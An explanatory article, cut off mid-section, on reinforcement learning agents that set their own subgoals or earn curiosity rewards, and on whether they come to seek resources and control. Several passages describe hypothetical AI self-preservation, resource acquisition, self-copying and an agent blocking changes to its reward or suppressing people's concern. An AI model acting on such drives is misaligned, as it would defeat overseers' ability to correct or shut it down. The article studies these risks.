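# Self-Set Subgoals and Curiosity Rewards in Agents That Learn from Experience, and Whether They Lead to Seeking Resources and Control

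## Agents that learn from experience and the worry about their subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns, by trial and error, to obtain more of a numerical signal called reward. The program is called an agent, and its environment is everything it interacts with. In most applications so far, people have chosen the task, such as winning at Go or keeping a data centre cool. Some researchers now want agents that also set themselves problems, learn skills for solving them, and build longer plans out of those skills. In related work, agents generate their own rewards, for instance when they encounter something surprising.

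Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2008 that a capable goal-directed system would find resources and control useful for almost any goal. An agent that sets its own subgoals might seem especially likely to seek resources and control, but whether it is depends on what those subgoals consist of.

### The learning loop

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes a simple loop in which an agent receives an observation and a reward at every time step and sends back an action. The reward is a single number, and the agent's goal is to maximize the total over time.

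A household robot that tidies a flat, for example, observes a camera picture and readings from its wheels and battery. Its actions are commands to its motors, and its reward is 1 whenever a toy lands in the toy box and 0 otherwise. The robot isn't given a floor plan, so it must learn the layout of the flat, like everything else, from its observations, actions and rewards. If it never switches off, its total reward has no end point, so designers either shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step or, as in the later steps of the Alberta Plan, use the average reward per step.

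The robot uses its observations to compute features, which are quantities that describe its state, such as how full the battery is or how likely it is that the door ahead is shut. Engineers can write features by hand, but The Alberta Plan proposes that the agent construct its own, and these may not match anything people have a word for.

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state, and much of the worry about subgoals already has a foothold here. Suppose eight toys lie on the floor and the battery is nearly flat. The robot's estimate is 1, because it will manage about one more toy before it stops. Then it rolls onto its charging dock. The reward on that step is 0, but the estimate jumps to 7. The standard learning rule, temporal-difference learning, computes an error:

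error = reward + value of the new state − value of the old state = 0 + 7 − 1 = 6

(This leaves out the discount on later rewards.) A positive error makes the robot more likely to repeat what it has just done, in this case docking. After enough repetitions, the states on the way to the dock also get high estimates, and the error shrinks towards zero. The robot seeks out charging because it predicts reward, even though nobody rewarded charging itself.

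Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, gives the same account of much longer projects. In the 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how an agent could work towards a payoff ten years away, such as selling a startup. Sutton compared it to chess, where taking a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move.

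The last two parts are the model and planning. The model predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. Planning means running the model forward to predict outcomes, scoring them with the value function, and adjusting the policy accordingly. With a decent model, the robot can work out that it should charge before starting on the bedroom, without first running out of battery there. The model may also predict the results of options, which are learned skills with a rule for when to stop. A plan can then include "go to the kitchen" as one step instead of ten thousand motor commands.

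The Alberta Plan departs from the usual picture of an agent by allowing more than one policy. The main policy learns to maximise reward, but the agent may have others that maximise something else, each with its own value function. These other policies can pursue goals the agent sets for itself.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and intrinsic rewards

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another. For the robot, tidiness as the reward measures it is the final goal and a charged battery is an instrumental one. To tell them apart, cut the link between them. Give the robot a battery that never runs down, let it go on learning, and the trips to the dock should die out, since they now only cost time. (Treating the reward as the agent's final goal is the Alberta Plan's convention. What a trained agent in fact ends up pursuing is a further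 question.)

An intrinsic reward is computed inside the agent, not supplied by the task. The robot might receive an extra 0.1 whenever its model wrongly predicts what lies behind a door. "Intrinsic" describes where the reward comes from, whereas "final" and "instrumental" describe why the agent pursues something, so both kinds of label can apply to the same quantity. Designers usually add a curiosity reward for an instrumental reason, because a robot that explores finds more toys. But once the 0.1 goes into the total that the robot maximises, surprise becomes part of the robot's final goal, and it will go on opening doors after it has found every toy.

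Sutton's own proposal has this form. When Patel asked what reward a general learning agent should have, Sutton said that the reward function is arbitrary (winning for a chess player, nuts for a squirrel) but should also include a component that rewards the agent for understanding its environment better.

The robot can now set itself a subtask, which is defined by a quantity it adds up along the way and a value for stopping. One of its features is high when the kitchen door is open, and its subtask is to reach a state where that feature is high. It practises until it has an option for opening the door.

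Within the option, the open door works like a final goal. The option's learning rule includes a bonus for stopping when the door is open, but nothing about what the open door is for. For the agent as a whole, the open door is instrumental, because planning picks the option only when the model predicts that more toys will end up in the box. The agent generates the bonus itself, so the bonus looks much like an intrinsic reward.

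Calling something a "subgoal" does little to settle whether an agent will pursue it only as a means to its main goal. That depends more on whether the bonus ever enters the total that the main policy maximises, and on whether the agent drops the subtask once it stops being useful. If the bonus stays out of that total and the agent drops useless subtasks, the robot opens doors only as a means. If either condition fails, it may open doors even when doing so doesn't serve any goal that people gave it.

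### The worry in its early forms

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, set out the basic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that, without special precautions, a robot built only to play good chess would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. No one would have to program these tendencies in, because the robot can't play chess when it is off and would play better with more computing power. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also listed drives to self-improve and to protect existing goals from change.

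The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom named self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality implies that a machine could be very clever without coming to want sensible things. Convergence gives a reason to expect similar behaviour from machines whose goals have nothing in common.

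The thesis that some subgoals are useful for most goals is hard to dispute within a single flat. Robots that tidy, cook or watch for burglars all do better with a charged battery, working motors and open doors. The dispute is about how far this extends. A tidying robot gains nothing from a second flat, and a robot whose only actions are motor commands cannot buy computing time. Even if something is useful for most goals, it may not be worth the effort of getting for a particular agent, given the actions open to it. The informal argument gives rather little support for the step from the first claim to the second.

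Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI. In interviews and talks that spring, he warned that people would give AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals, because such systems get more done. He said these systems would soon find that gaining more control is a very good subgoal, since it helps with nearly all the others.

Hinton's claim differs from Omohundro's, although people often confuse the two. Hinton argues that the ability to invent subgoals makes trouble possible. Omohundro's chess robot needs no such special ability, because planning towards its one goal is enough to produce subgoals, just as a value function was enough to send the tidying robot to its dock.

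### Who is building such agents

The Alberta Plan comes from the University of Alberta and its partner institutes in Edmonton, and lays out twelve steps of research. Step 10 introduces subtasks. Step 11 is the OaK architecture (short for Options and Knowledge), in which the agent keeps making subtasks and replacing the ones that prove useless. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton says the aim is superintelligence that arises from an agent's experience.

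The plan also requires "temporal uniformity", meaning that the agent has no separate training period and that any procedure for constructing its subtasks runs on every time step. An OaK agent would therefore never have a finished set of goals that someone could examine before release.

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton argued to a wider audience that systems trained on human text and human ratings cannot get far beyond what people already know, and that agents should instead learn from long streams of their own experience. They want "grounded" rewards, which are based on the measured consequences of an action rather than a rater's opinion of it, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a tutor, or carbon dioxide levels for a climate scientist.

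Their list of possible reward signals also includes profit, sales and income. An agent with one of these rewards would seek resources because its designers told it to maximise them, so we don't need the convergence argument to predict that behaviour.

Both men now run companies. On 13 July 2026, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed announced that they were leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI firm, to found Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). They want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

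In Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, the founders acknowledged that much is still missing. Sutton said that no system in the field yet learns a model and then plans with it. That is wrong as stated, since DeepMind's MuZero did so for Atari games, Go and chess. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system discovered for itself, which is the ability that matters for self-set subgoals. Over the next couple of years, Oak Lab aims to build networks that can keep learning without overwriting what they have already learned.

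Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported in September that the London firm had raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round ever, and had since added six cofounders, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. The British government is an investor through its fund Sovereign AI (2026), which also helps the startups it backs get time on the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

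Two of Ineffable's backers, Huang and Lin, describe its planned product in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as a "superlearner" that learns everything from the results of its own actions, without pre-training or imitating people. Ineffable is committed to reinforcement learning in general. The detailed public blueprint for agents that invent their own subtasks is still the Alberta one.

### What the builders think about the risk

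The Alberta Plan addresses the matter in one sentence, in which Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that any powerful technology can be abused but say they are convinced that "more far-sighted and complex intelligence will overall be good for the world". They give no argument for this, and none of the plan's twelve steps concerns safety or limits on the subtasks an agent may set itself.

Silver and Sutton accept that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own leave people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems which move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also see three benefits. An agent that learns continually could notice that its behaviour is distressing people and change it. Its designers could let the reward function adapt to human feedback, so that the reward would change when people showed concern, before a paperclip-maximising agent had used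 up the Earth. And experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement.

The second benefit is the most important, and the one that Omohundro's argument challenges most directly. An agent that plans far enough ahead to maximise its present reward has a reason to prevent changes to that reward, or to keep people from showing the concern that would trigger them. Correction by trial and error works on agents that cannot yet do this. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

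Silver has since offered another reassurance, reported in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, a 2026 article about his company. He expects developing agents in simulations to help, because researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. That would be real evidence, but Sutton, his former co-author, told Sequoia that the world is so much more complex than any simulation that agents must keep learning after they enter it. If so, good conduct in a simulation is weak evidence of good conduct in the real world, and weaker still if the agent keeps inventing subgoals there. Learning in simulation also weakens the brake that slow physical experiments were supposed to provide.

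Sutton told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and then argued that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will in time gain resources and power.

The last step comes close to what Omohundro and Bostrom feared, except that Sutton offers it as a forecast and encourages people to think positively about it. He does not derive it from subgoals or any other mechanism. When Patel suggested giving AI systems robust and prosocial values, as parents try to do with children, Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on, though he added that change should be voluntary, not imposed. In the 2026 interview with Sequoia, he rejected the suggestion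 that success at Oak Lab would make humans irrelevant. That is compatible with his forecast, since people can matter without being in charge, but it should not reassure anyone who was worried by the forecast.

He does see one danger in the goals of such systems. An agent that sends out copies of itself to learn, and then merges what they bring back, could take in hidden goals along with the knowledge, and those goals could change or destroy it. These goals would come from outside the agent, whereas the older worry is about goals the agent sets for itself in the ordinary course of its job.

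Part of that worry applies to any agent that maximises reward, whether or not it uses OaK or sets its own subgoals. The tidying robot went to its dock because of its value function and its reward for toys, before it had set itself any subtasks. A much stronger planner with the same reward might do much more than go to its dock. It remains an open question whether inventing subgoals adds to the danger of maximising reward.

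## How an Alberta Plan agent invents and solves its own subproblems

Self-set subgoals could make an agent more dangerous by making it a better planner or by drawing it away from its reward. How likely they are to draw it away depends on how the agent makes them and what it does with them.

Sutton's abstract for *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps: construct a feature, pose a subtask based on it, learn an option that solves the subtask, learn a model of the option, and plan with the model. The last four make up the STOMP progression (SubTask, Option, Model, Planning).

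The mathematics comes from a 2022 paper by Sutton, Machado and colleagues, *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They took the four STOMP steps from the original 1999 paper on options, and their main addition was a new kind of subtask.

### Constructing a feature

The agent combines features it already has into new ones. The tidying robot might have one feature that is high when a door handle is in view and another that is high when its arm is stretched out. Together they could make a third, which is high when the robot is about to grasp a handle. In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues describe this as generating promising candidates and then testing them. The agent can keep and gather data about only a limited number of features, so it must drop weak ones to make room. The plan does not specify how the agent should build new features or choose which old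 ones to drop.

Sutton has since described a more concrete method. A neural network usually starts with random internal settings, called weights, and training adjusts each one slightly to reduce the network's error. Sutton told Sequoia that training gradually uses up the variety that the initial randomness provided. An algorithm called continual backprop therefore keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training tests whether they help. Sutton also wants every weight to have its own learned step size, which controls how far one new example can move it. Most weights would then barely move, so the robot could spend a morning learning in the kitchen without losing what it knew about the bedroom.

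### Posing a subtask

The next step takes one feature, together with the agent's current value function, and produces an exactly defined problem. The problem has the form of a general value function, which extends the ordinary value function so that it can add up things other than reward. It has these parts:

- The cumulant, c, is the quantity to add up at each step.
- The stopping function, β, gives the probability of stopping in each state.
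- The stopping value, z, is a one-off amount that the agent adds when it stops.

If the agent stops after K steps, having passed through states S₁, S₂ and so on, the general value function is the expected value of

c(S₁) + γ c(S₂) + … + γ^(K−1) c(S_K) + γ^(K−1) z(S_K)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks later amounts.

The cumulant and the stopping value define the subtask and stay fixed while the agent works on it. The agent varies how it behaves and when it stops, which together make up an option. Solving the subtask means finding the option with the highest expected total. Stopping has no effect on the world, and the robot moves on to something else from wherever it is.

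Nearly every kind of subtask in the literature fits this form. For the shortest path to a door, a designer sets the cumulant to −1 per step and the stopping value to zero at the door and minus infinity everywhere else. For a curious agent, the cumulant might be surprise or learning progress. Neither sum includes the original reward, so a robot practising the shortest path would knock over any vase in its way, even if its real task carried a penalty for broken vases.

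A reward-respecting subtask keeps the original reward as its cumulant, so a broken vase costs the robot as much in practice as it does on the main task. (This protection reaches no further than the reward does. If nobody thought to include a penalty for vases, the robot has no more reason to spare them while opening doors than while tidying.)

The stopping value needs to reflect how good a state is for the main task, because the robot will have to carry on from there. But it can't simply equal the state's estimated value, or the subtask would be the main task over again and solving it would probably add nothing new. So Sutton and his co-authors add a bonus for the chosen feature. They assume a value function that multiplies each feature xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, which they write as w·x(s). The stopping value for feature i is then

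zᵢ(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + bᵢxᵢ(s)

The middle term subtracts the feature's current contribution to the estimate. The last term adds the feature back with a more optimistic weight, bᵢ, called the bonus weight.

Suppose the kitchen door is open, so xᵢ = 1. The robot values this state at 0.4, of which the door contributes wᵢ = 0.1. With a bonus weight of 1, the stopping value is 0.4 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.3, which is 0.9 more than the state's ordinary value. With the door shut, xᵢ = 0 and there is no bonus. If the robot nearly drained its battery while opening the door, the state's ordinary value might be only 0.1, and the stopping value would be 0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.0. The robot therefore learns to favour ways of opening the door that leave it well placed for its real job, unless the bonus weight is so large that differences in ordinary value hardly matter.

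A subtask for feature i is worthwhile only if wᵢ, the feature's contribution to value, is sometimes high and sometimes low. The bonus weight is then one of the higher values of wᵢ. For example, an open kitchen door is worth a lot when there are toys in the kitchen and nothing when they are all in the bedroom, so the robot benefits from already knowing how to open it. A toy held over the toy box is always worth about 1, so that feature doesn't merit a subtask. The robot can learn its value once, and planning never has to revise it.

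Under this rule, a resource that is equally valuable at all times does not qualify for a subtask, however valuable it is. The main policy would still pursue it, because the value function already scores it highly. Many resources would qualify, though, because their value changes with circumstances. A full battery matters more to the robot when eight toys lie on the floor than when one does.

### Learning the option

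The agent now searches for the option, meaning a way of behaving and a rule for stopping, that earns the most on the subtask. It learns from temporal-difference errors, as on the main task, except that the outcome also includes the stopping value when the option stops. The option stops as soon as the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing.

An agent can learn about many options without carrying out any of them from start to finish. Sutton and colleagues use an off-policy algorithm, which means the agent follows one policy while learning about others. If a robot wandering at random takes an action that its door-opening option would have been three times as likely to take, the update to that option counts three times as much. The robot could therefore get better at opening doors while looking for toys.

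### Learning a model and planning with it

For each option, the agent then learns a model that predicts, from any starting state, how much reward it will collect before the option stops. The model also predicts what the agent's features will be at that point, discounted for the time taken, but not the steps in between. For "open the kitchen door", the robot might predict no reward, an open door and a slightly emptier battery.

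To plan, the agent considers every action and option available in a state. For each, it adds the predicted reward to the value of the predicted outcome. Then it moves its estimate of the state's value towards the highest total and repeats the process for other states.

This calculation leaves out the bonus. The model predicts only the original reward, and the outcome's value comes from the main value function, with the ordinary weight wᵢ. The open door that counted for 1.3 during practice counts for 0.4 in planning (before the discount for the time it takes to get there). When there are no toys in the kitchen, wᵢ falls and planning gives no reason to choose the option, although the robot still has the skill.

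So the bonus isn't part of the total that the main policy maximises, but it still affects what the robot does while the option is running. How much that matters depends on whether the agent must finish an option once it starts or can reconsider at every step.

### The two-room experiment

Sutton and his co-authors tested the idea in a grid of 72 cells, divided into two rooms with a single hallway cell between them. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, which ends the episode. A penalty region lies between the start and the hallway, and every step in it gives a reward of -1. All other moves give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The best route goes around the penalty region and reaches the goal on the eighteenth step, so its discounted return is 0.99^17, or about 0.843.

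The researchers set a subtask for reaching the hallway, with a bonus weight of 1, and had the agent wander at random while it learned. The resulting option goes down from the start and around the penalty region, which a shortest-path option for the same hallway would cross. The agent then spent 50,000 random steps learning models of the option and of the four basic moves, though about 20,000 were enough for near-optimal planning.

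Such an option speeds up planning. The hallway is six steps from the goal, so its value is 0.99^5, or 0.951. The option takes twelve steps to get there and incurs no penalty. Once the agent knows the hallway's value, a single look-ahead with the option gives the start a value of 0.99^12 × 0.951 = 0.843, which is correct. With only the basic moves, planning has to carry the same information back to the start one cell at a time. By contrast, the model of the shortest-path option includes all the penalties on the way, so it is of little use for planning from the start.

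All the versions eventually found the best policy, but the one with the reward-respecting option found it much faster. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than planning with the four moves alone. This may be partly because an extra option means five look-aheads at each update instead of four, but the reward-respecting option also required five and was still much faster.

From cells in the second room that are close to the hallway, the learned option turns back towards the hallway and away from the goal, because the bonus there is nearer than the reward. This does no harm in the experiment, because planning leaves out the bonus, so the agent does better from those cells by walking to the goal. But it shows that a "reward-respecting" option can still head the wrong way for the main task in some places.

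### Four rooms and three rival methods

The harder test used four rooms joined by four hallways, again with penalty regions. Here a move goes in the intended direction only two times out of three, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. The researchers compared four ways of producing options, with four options from each:

- Reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, with a bonus weight of 1.
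- Shortest-path options for the same hallways, which ignore the penalties.
- Eigenoptions, which ignore the task's reward altogether. The agent works out which cells connect to which, derives from this a few features that change gradually across the whole grid, and earns an intrinsic reward for moving in the direction in which one of them rises.
- Options from a method called option-critic, which poses no subtasks. It starts with random options and adjusts them to earn more of the main task's reward.

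Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by the shortest-path options, the eigenoptions and the option-critic options. Planning with the basic moves alone was slower at first than planning with eigenoptions, but ended slightly ahead of every other method.

The researchers warn that this final lead may not mean anything. They plotted the agent's own estimate of the starting position's value, and several methods ended with estimates above the highest possible value. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to select ones that are too high. They also had the agents act on their plans and averaged the rewards, but those results were noisier and the methods were harder to tell apart.

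Options could not have produced a better final plan, because every policy available with options is also available with basic moves. They can only help the agent find a good policy sooner. This advantage is temporary in four small rooms, but it would matter much more in a problem as large as chess, where planning never finishes and the agent has to act on whatever it has worked out so far.

Option-critic came last even though its options pursue the task's reward. The researchers mainly blame its training, in which it learned good behaviour along the routes it usually took but little about the rest of the grid, while planning used states sampled from all of it. They also note that without separate stopping values it rarely produced four distinct, useful options. Keeping the original reward is therefore not enough to give an agent skills that differ from one another, and it also needs the bonuses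 or something like them.

These experiments have a large gap as evidence about agents that invent their own subgoals, because the researchers chose the hallways themselves. Each cell also had its own feature, so "attaining a feature" just meant reaching a certain cell. The steps of STOMP ran one after another instead of all at once. The results support a claim about which subtasks are useful once somebody has chosen the features. Sutton and his co-authors say that using features as subgoals is arguably the most novel and most unproved of their ideas.

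### What OaK adds

In a talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026, Sutton called for giving the agent full power to define subproblems, according to a Chinese news report by 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He illustrated the idea at MIT in May with a video of a baby going from toy to toy and finding out what it could do with each, as described in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). No designer could build in all the problems a child sets itself this way, and Sutton thinks the same is true for a general AI agent.

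In the Alberta Plan, by Sutton and colleagues, the agent ranks its features and turns the highest-ranked ones into reward-respecting subtasks. OaK adds continual feedback by having the agent track how useful each feature, subtask, option and option model has been. A natural test of an option's usefulness, from the 2022 work on reward-respecting subtasks, is whether planning picks it as the best choice in at least some state. If an option's model never proves useful in planning, the agent eventually deletes the model, the option and the subtask, and tries a feature that has not yet had a subtask. The agent also keeps re-ranking the features, so its set of subtasks keeps changing.

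This process could also build on itself. A robot that can open doors can enter new rooms, where it may construct features it could not have formed in the hall, and some of those features may become new subtasks. Sutton intends computing power to be the only limit on how abstract the results become.

The agent can delete subgoals that are no longer useful. If the family fits doors that open by themselves, the robot should stop choosing its door-opening option when it plans, and eventually delete it. But the agent judges subgoals only by how much they help it get reward, so the robot would keep a skill for getting into the neighbours' flat as long as that skill brought in more toys.

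Deciding when to delete a subgoal is also difficult, and the Alberta Plan has no rule for it. A skill that the robot needs once a year looks useless for the other 364 days, so an agent that deletes quickly loses valuable skills that it rarely needs. An agent that deletes slowly keeps obsolete subgoals.

OaK would also have an "option keyboard", with one key for each subtask. The agent can press several keys at once, with varying force, and the chord stands for a new option. In one design, the chord blends existing options in fixed proportions. In the other, it defines a new subtask, which keeps the usual reward and has a stopping value that depends on all the chosen features together. The robot might combine "door open" with "toy in gripper" to get an option that ends with both. Even ignoring how hard each key is pressed, 20 keys allow more than a million combinations. People who saw only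 a list of the agent's basic subtasks would therefore know rather little about everything it could set out to do.

### How much of this exists

Nobody has yet built a complete OaK agent. In his 2025 talk, Sutton assessed the progress on each part. Some parts seemed to be done, and others would be done if networks could reliably keep learning. For some, he had many ideas but no specific proposal. He thought others would be easy but couldn't be started until the rest were ready.

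The assessment had changed little by the following summer. Sutton told his MIT audience that reliable continual learning was still missing, and that this was the main reason he could not show large-scale examples of OaK, as The Tech reported. When he and Javed launched Oak Lab in July, he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. That month he also said that OaK could not be implemented yet, and that human-level general AI might take another five, ten or even twenty years, as 胡 reported. The founders told Sequoia that they will have implemented the architecture if everything goes right.

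Several of the parts work separately. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2024), by Lo, Roice and colleagues in Alberta, describes an agent that plans over a small set of subgoals and uses the results to speed up ordinary learning. The agent gets extra reward for moving to a state with a higher value in the plan and loses some for moving to one with a lower value. After accounting for discounting, these gains and losses cancel over a round trip, so the agent can't earn extra reward by going in circles and its best policy stays the same. This is another way for subgoals to guide an agent without becoming part of what it ultimately pursues.

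Agents with this addition learned much faster in a four-room grid and improved at a game of steering a ball round obstacles. However, badly chosen subgoals could make learning worse. The researchers also supplied the subgoals themselves and trained the models in advance.

Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, came closer to the full sequence. Their agent learns options together with a model of what those options achieve, and uses the model to decide what to try. On three Atari games known to be hard to explore, it mastered more skills than the methods they compared it with. But people chose the goals and ordered them by difficulty, and the agent received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. When it got stuck, a language model suggested which of its existing skills might be a useful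 step toward the goal.

In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) focus mainly on the choice of features. They object that STOMP assumes somebody has already provided suitable features, and that it makes a subgoal of every one. (The second objection applies more to the basic idea than to the Alberta Plan, which uses only the highest-ranked features.) They also criticise methods that try to recreate an entire situation. Someone who has just balanced on a bicycle for the first time wants to repeat the balance and the speed, but not the weather or the colour of their T-shirt.

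When their agent encounters something unusually novel, it identifies which parts of the image account for the novelty and uses only those parts to define a subgoal. On three image-based tasks, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it outperformed agents without options and a version whose subgoals covered the whole image. It relies on ready-made computer-vision tools to divide up the image, and it chooses one option to explore from in each episode instead of planning a sequence.

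*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) introduces Wayfarer, the most complete agent so far at finding its own skills. Machado also co-authored the work on reward-respecting subtasks. Wayfarer learns its features, options and main policy together from a single stream of play, without being given subgoals. Its options are developed from the eigenoptions in the four-room test. For each of its slowly changing features, it learns one option that raises the feature and another that lowers it. On ten especially hard Atari games, it achieved the best results of any agent that learns from a single stream of experience.

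Wayfarer has no model of the world, so it does not plan with its options as OaK would. It learns the options without using the game's score, while its main policy learns only from that score, so here too the rewards for subgoals stay out of the main total. The agent chooses an option when it expects that to lead to more points. Lintunen and Machado found that it seems to favour options at the edge of what it has explored and basic actions once an area becomes familiar.

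Lintunen and Machado also point out that rewards are rare in many of the hardest games, so methods whose subtasks depend on the original reward have nothing to learn from until the agent finds one. STOMP's rule for choosing features has the same problem. An agent that has never found a reward may estimate that every feature contributes nothing, so no feature's contribution varies and none qualifies for a subtask. The two-room experiment avoided this because people had chosen both the hallway and its bonus.

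An OaK agent in a world with few rewards would therefore need some other signal to start practising. Agents that currently discover skills from images practise in response to signals they generate themselves, such as novelty or the change in a feature. It is not yet known whether reward-respecting subtasks can replace those signals outside small grid worlds or would have to work alongside them.

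## Rewards for novelty and learning progress

Designers usually give an agent a curiosity reward because its task reward is too rare to learn from. In the simplest arrangement, the agent adds the two together at every step:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The designer chooses the weight β. The curiosity reward is then part of the agent's final goal, unlike the bonus in a reward-respecting subtask. How the agent pursues this reward, and whether it ever finishes, depends on which quantity the designer rewards.

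### Rewards for surprise

One obvious novelty reward is prediction error, the size of the agent's mistake when it predicts what it will observe next. But if the prediction covers every pixel of a camera image, a robot by a window can collect reward all day by watching leaves move in the wind.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tried to remove the leaves from the calculation. Their reward is

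intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) is a list of features computed from the new observation, φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. The double bars mean that the agent squares each difference and adds up the results. To get the features, the researchers trained a network to look at the observations before and after a step and work out which action the agent took in between. Leaves are no help with that puzzle, so the features tend to leave them out.

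The resulting agent is curious mainly about things its own actions affect. With curiosity as its only reward, it crossed a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros., and what it learned there helped it explore later levels faster.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) then ran purely curious agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the score, but those using the features just described still scored higher than random play in about 75% of the Atari games. In Mario, an agent with simpler features and much more parallel training reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

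The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, so to the agents, dying was like any other event. The agents still learned to avoid it, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. This is a small case of self-preservation as an instrumental goal, but a fragile one, since a death that led somewhere new would have attracted them.

These scores probably overstate how useful curiosity is. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers put new things where they want players to go, so seeking novelty often earns points. In games where it didn't, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

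Random network distillation, a method from largely the same team, rewards unfamiliarity instead. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network f whose weights are random and never change. It turns each screen x into a list of numbers that mean nothing, but are always the same for the same screen. A second network, f̂, learns to copy those numbers on the screens the agent visits. The reward is the copying error:

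intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The copy is accurate only for familiar screens. The agent no longer has to predict what happens next, so unpredictability alone does not produce a reward.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The new agent averaged 8,152 points, against 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus. A version rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen scored only 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random and an agent at the doorway could not predict which room it would be in next.

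Once the successful agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often began playing with dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

The agent was also bad at saving keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, each door uses up a key, and the last room lies behind two doors. To reach that room, the agent must leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them, which it almost never did. An agent that valued resources for what they would let it discover later would have hoarded keys, but this one didn't look far enough ahead.

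### The noisy television in numbers

Researchers call the general trap the noisy-TV problem. Suppose the tidying robot finds a television whose screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random each time the robot presses a button. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 on every press. A toy piano sits next to the television, and the robot's error in predicting the piano's notes halves with each visit. Learning progress is the drop in error since the previous visit.

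| Visit | TV: error | TV: progress | Piano: error | Piano: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A robot rewarded for prediction error chooses the piano for the first two visits. From the third visit on, the television gives more reward, and it keeps giving 0.25 per press for as long as the robot presses. A thousand presses give 250, while the piano never gives more than 1.6 in total.

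A robot rewarded for progress gets no reward from the television. If it had started with a bad guess, say 0.9, its average error would have been 0.41. It would have earned 0.16 for learning that black and white are equally likely, and no more after that.

Burda and colleagues built this trap in a maze of nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, but one that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Features based on the agent's own actions did not solve the problem, because those actions now included changing the channel.

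### Rewards for learning

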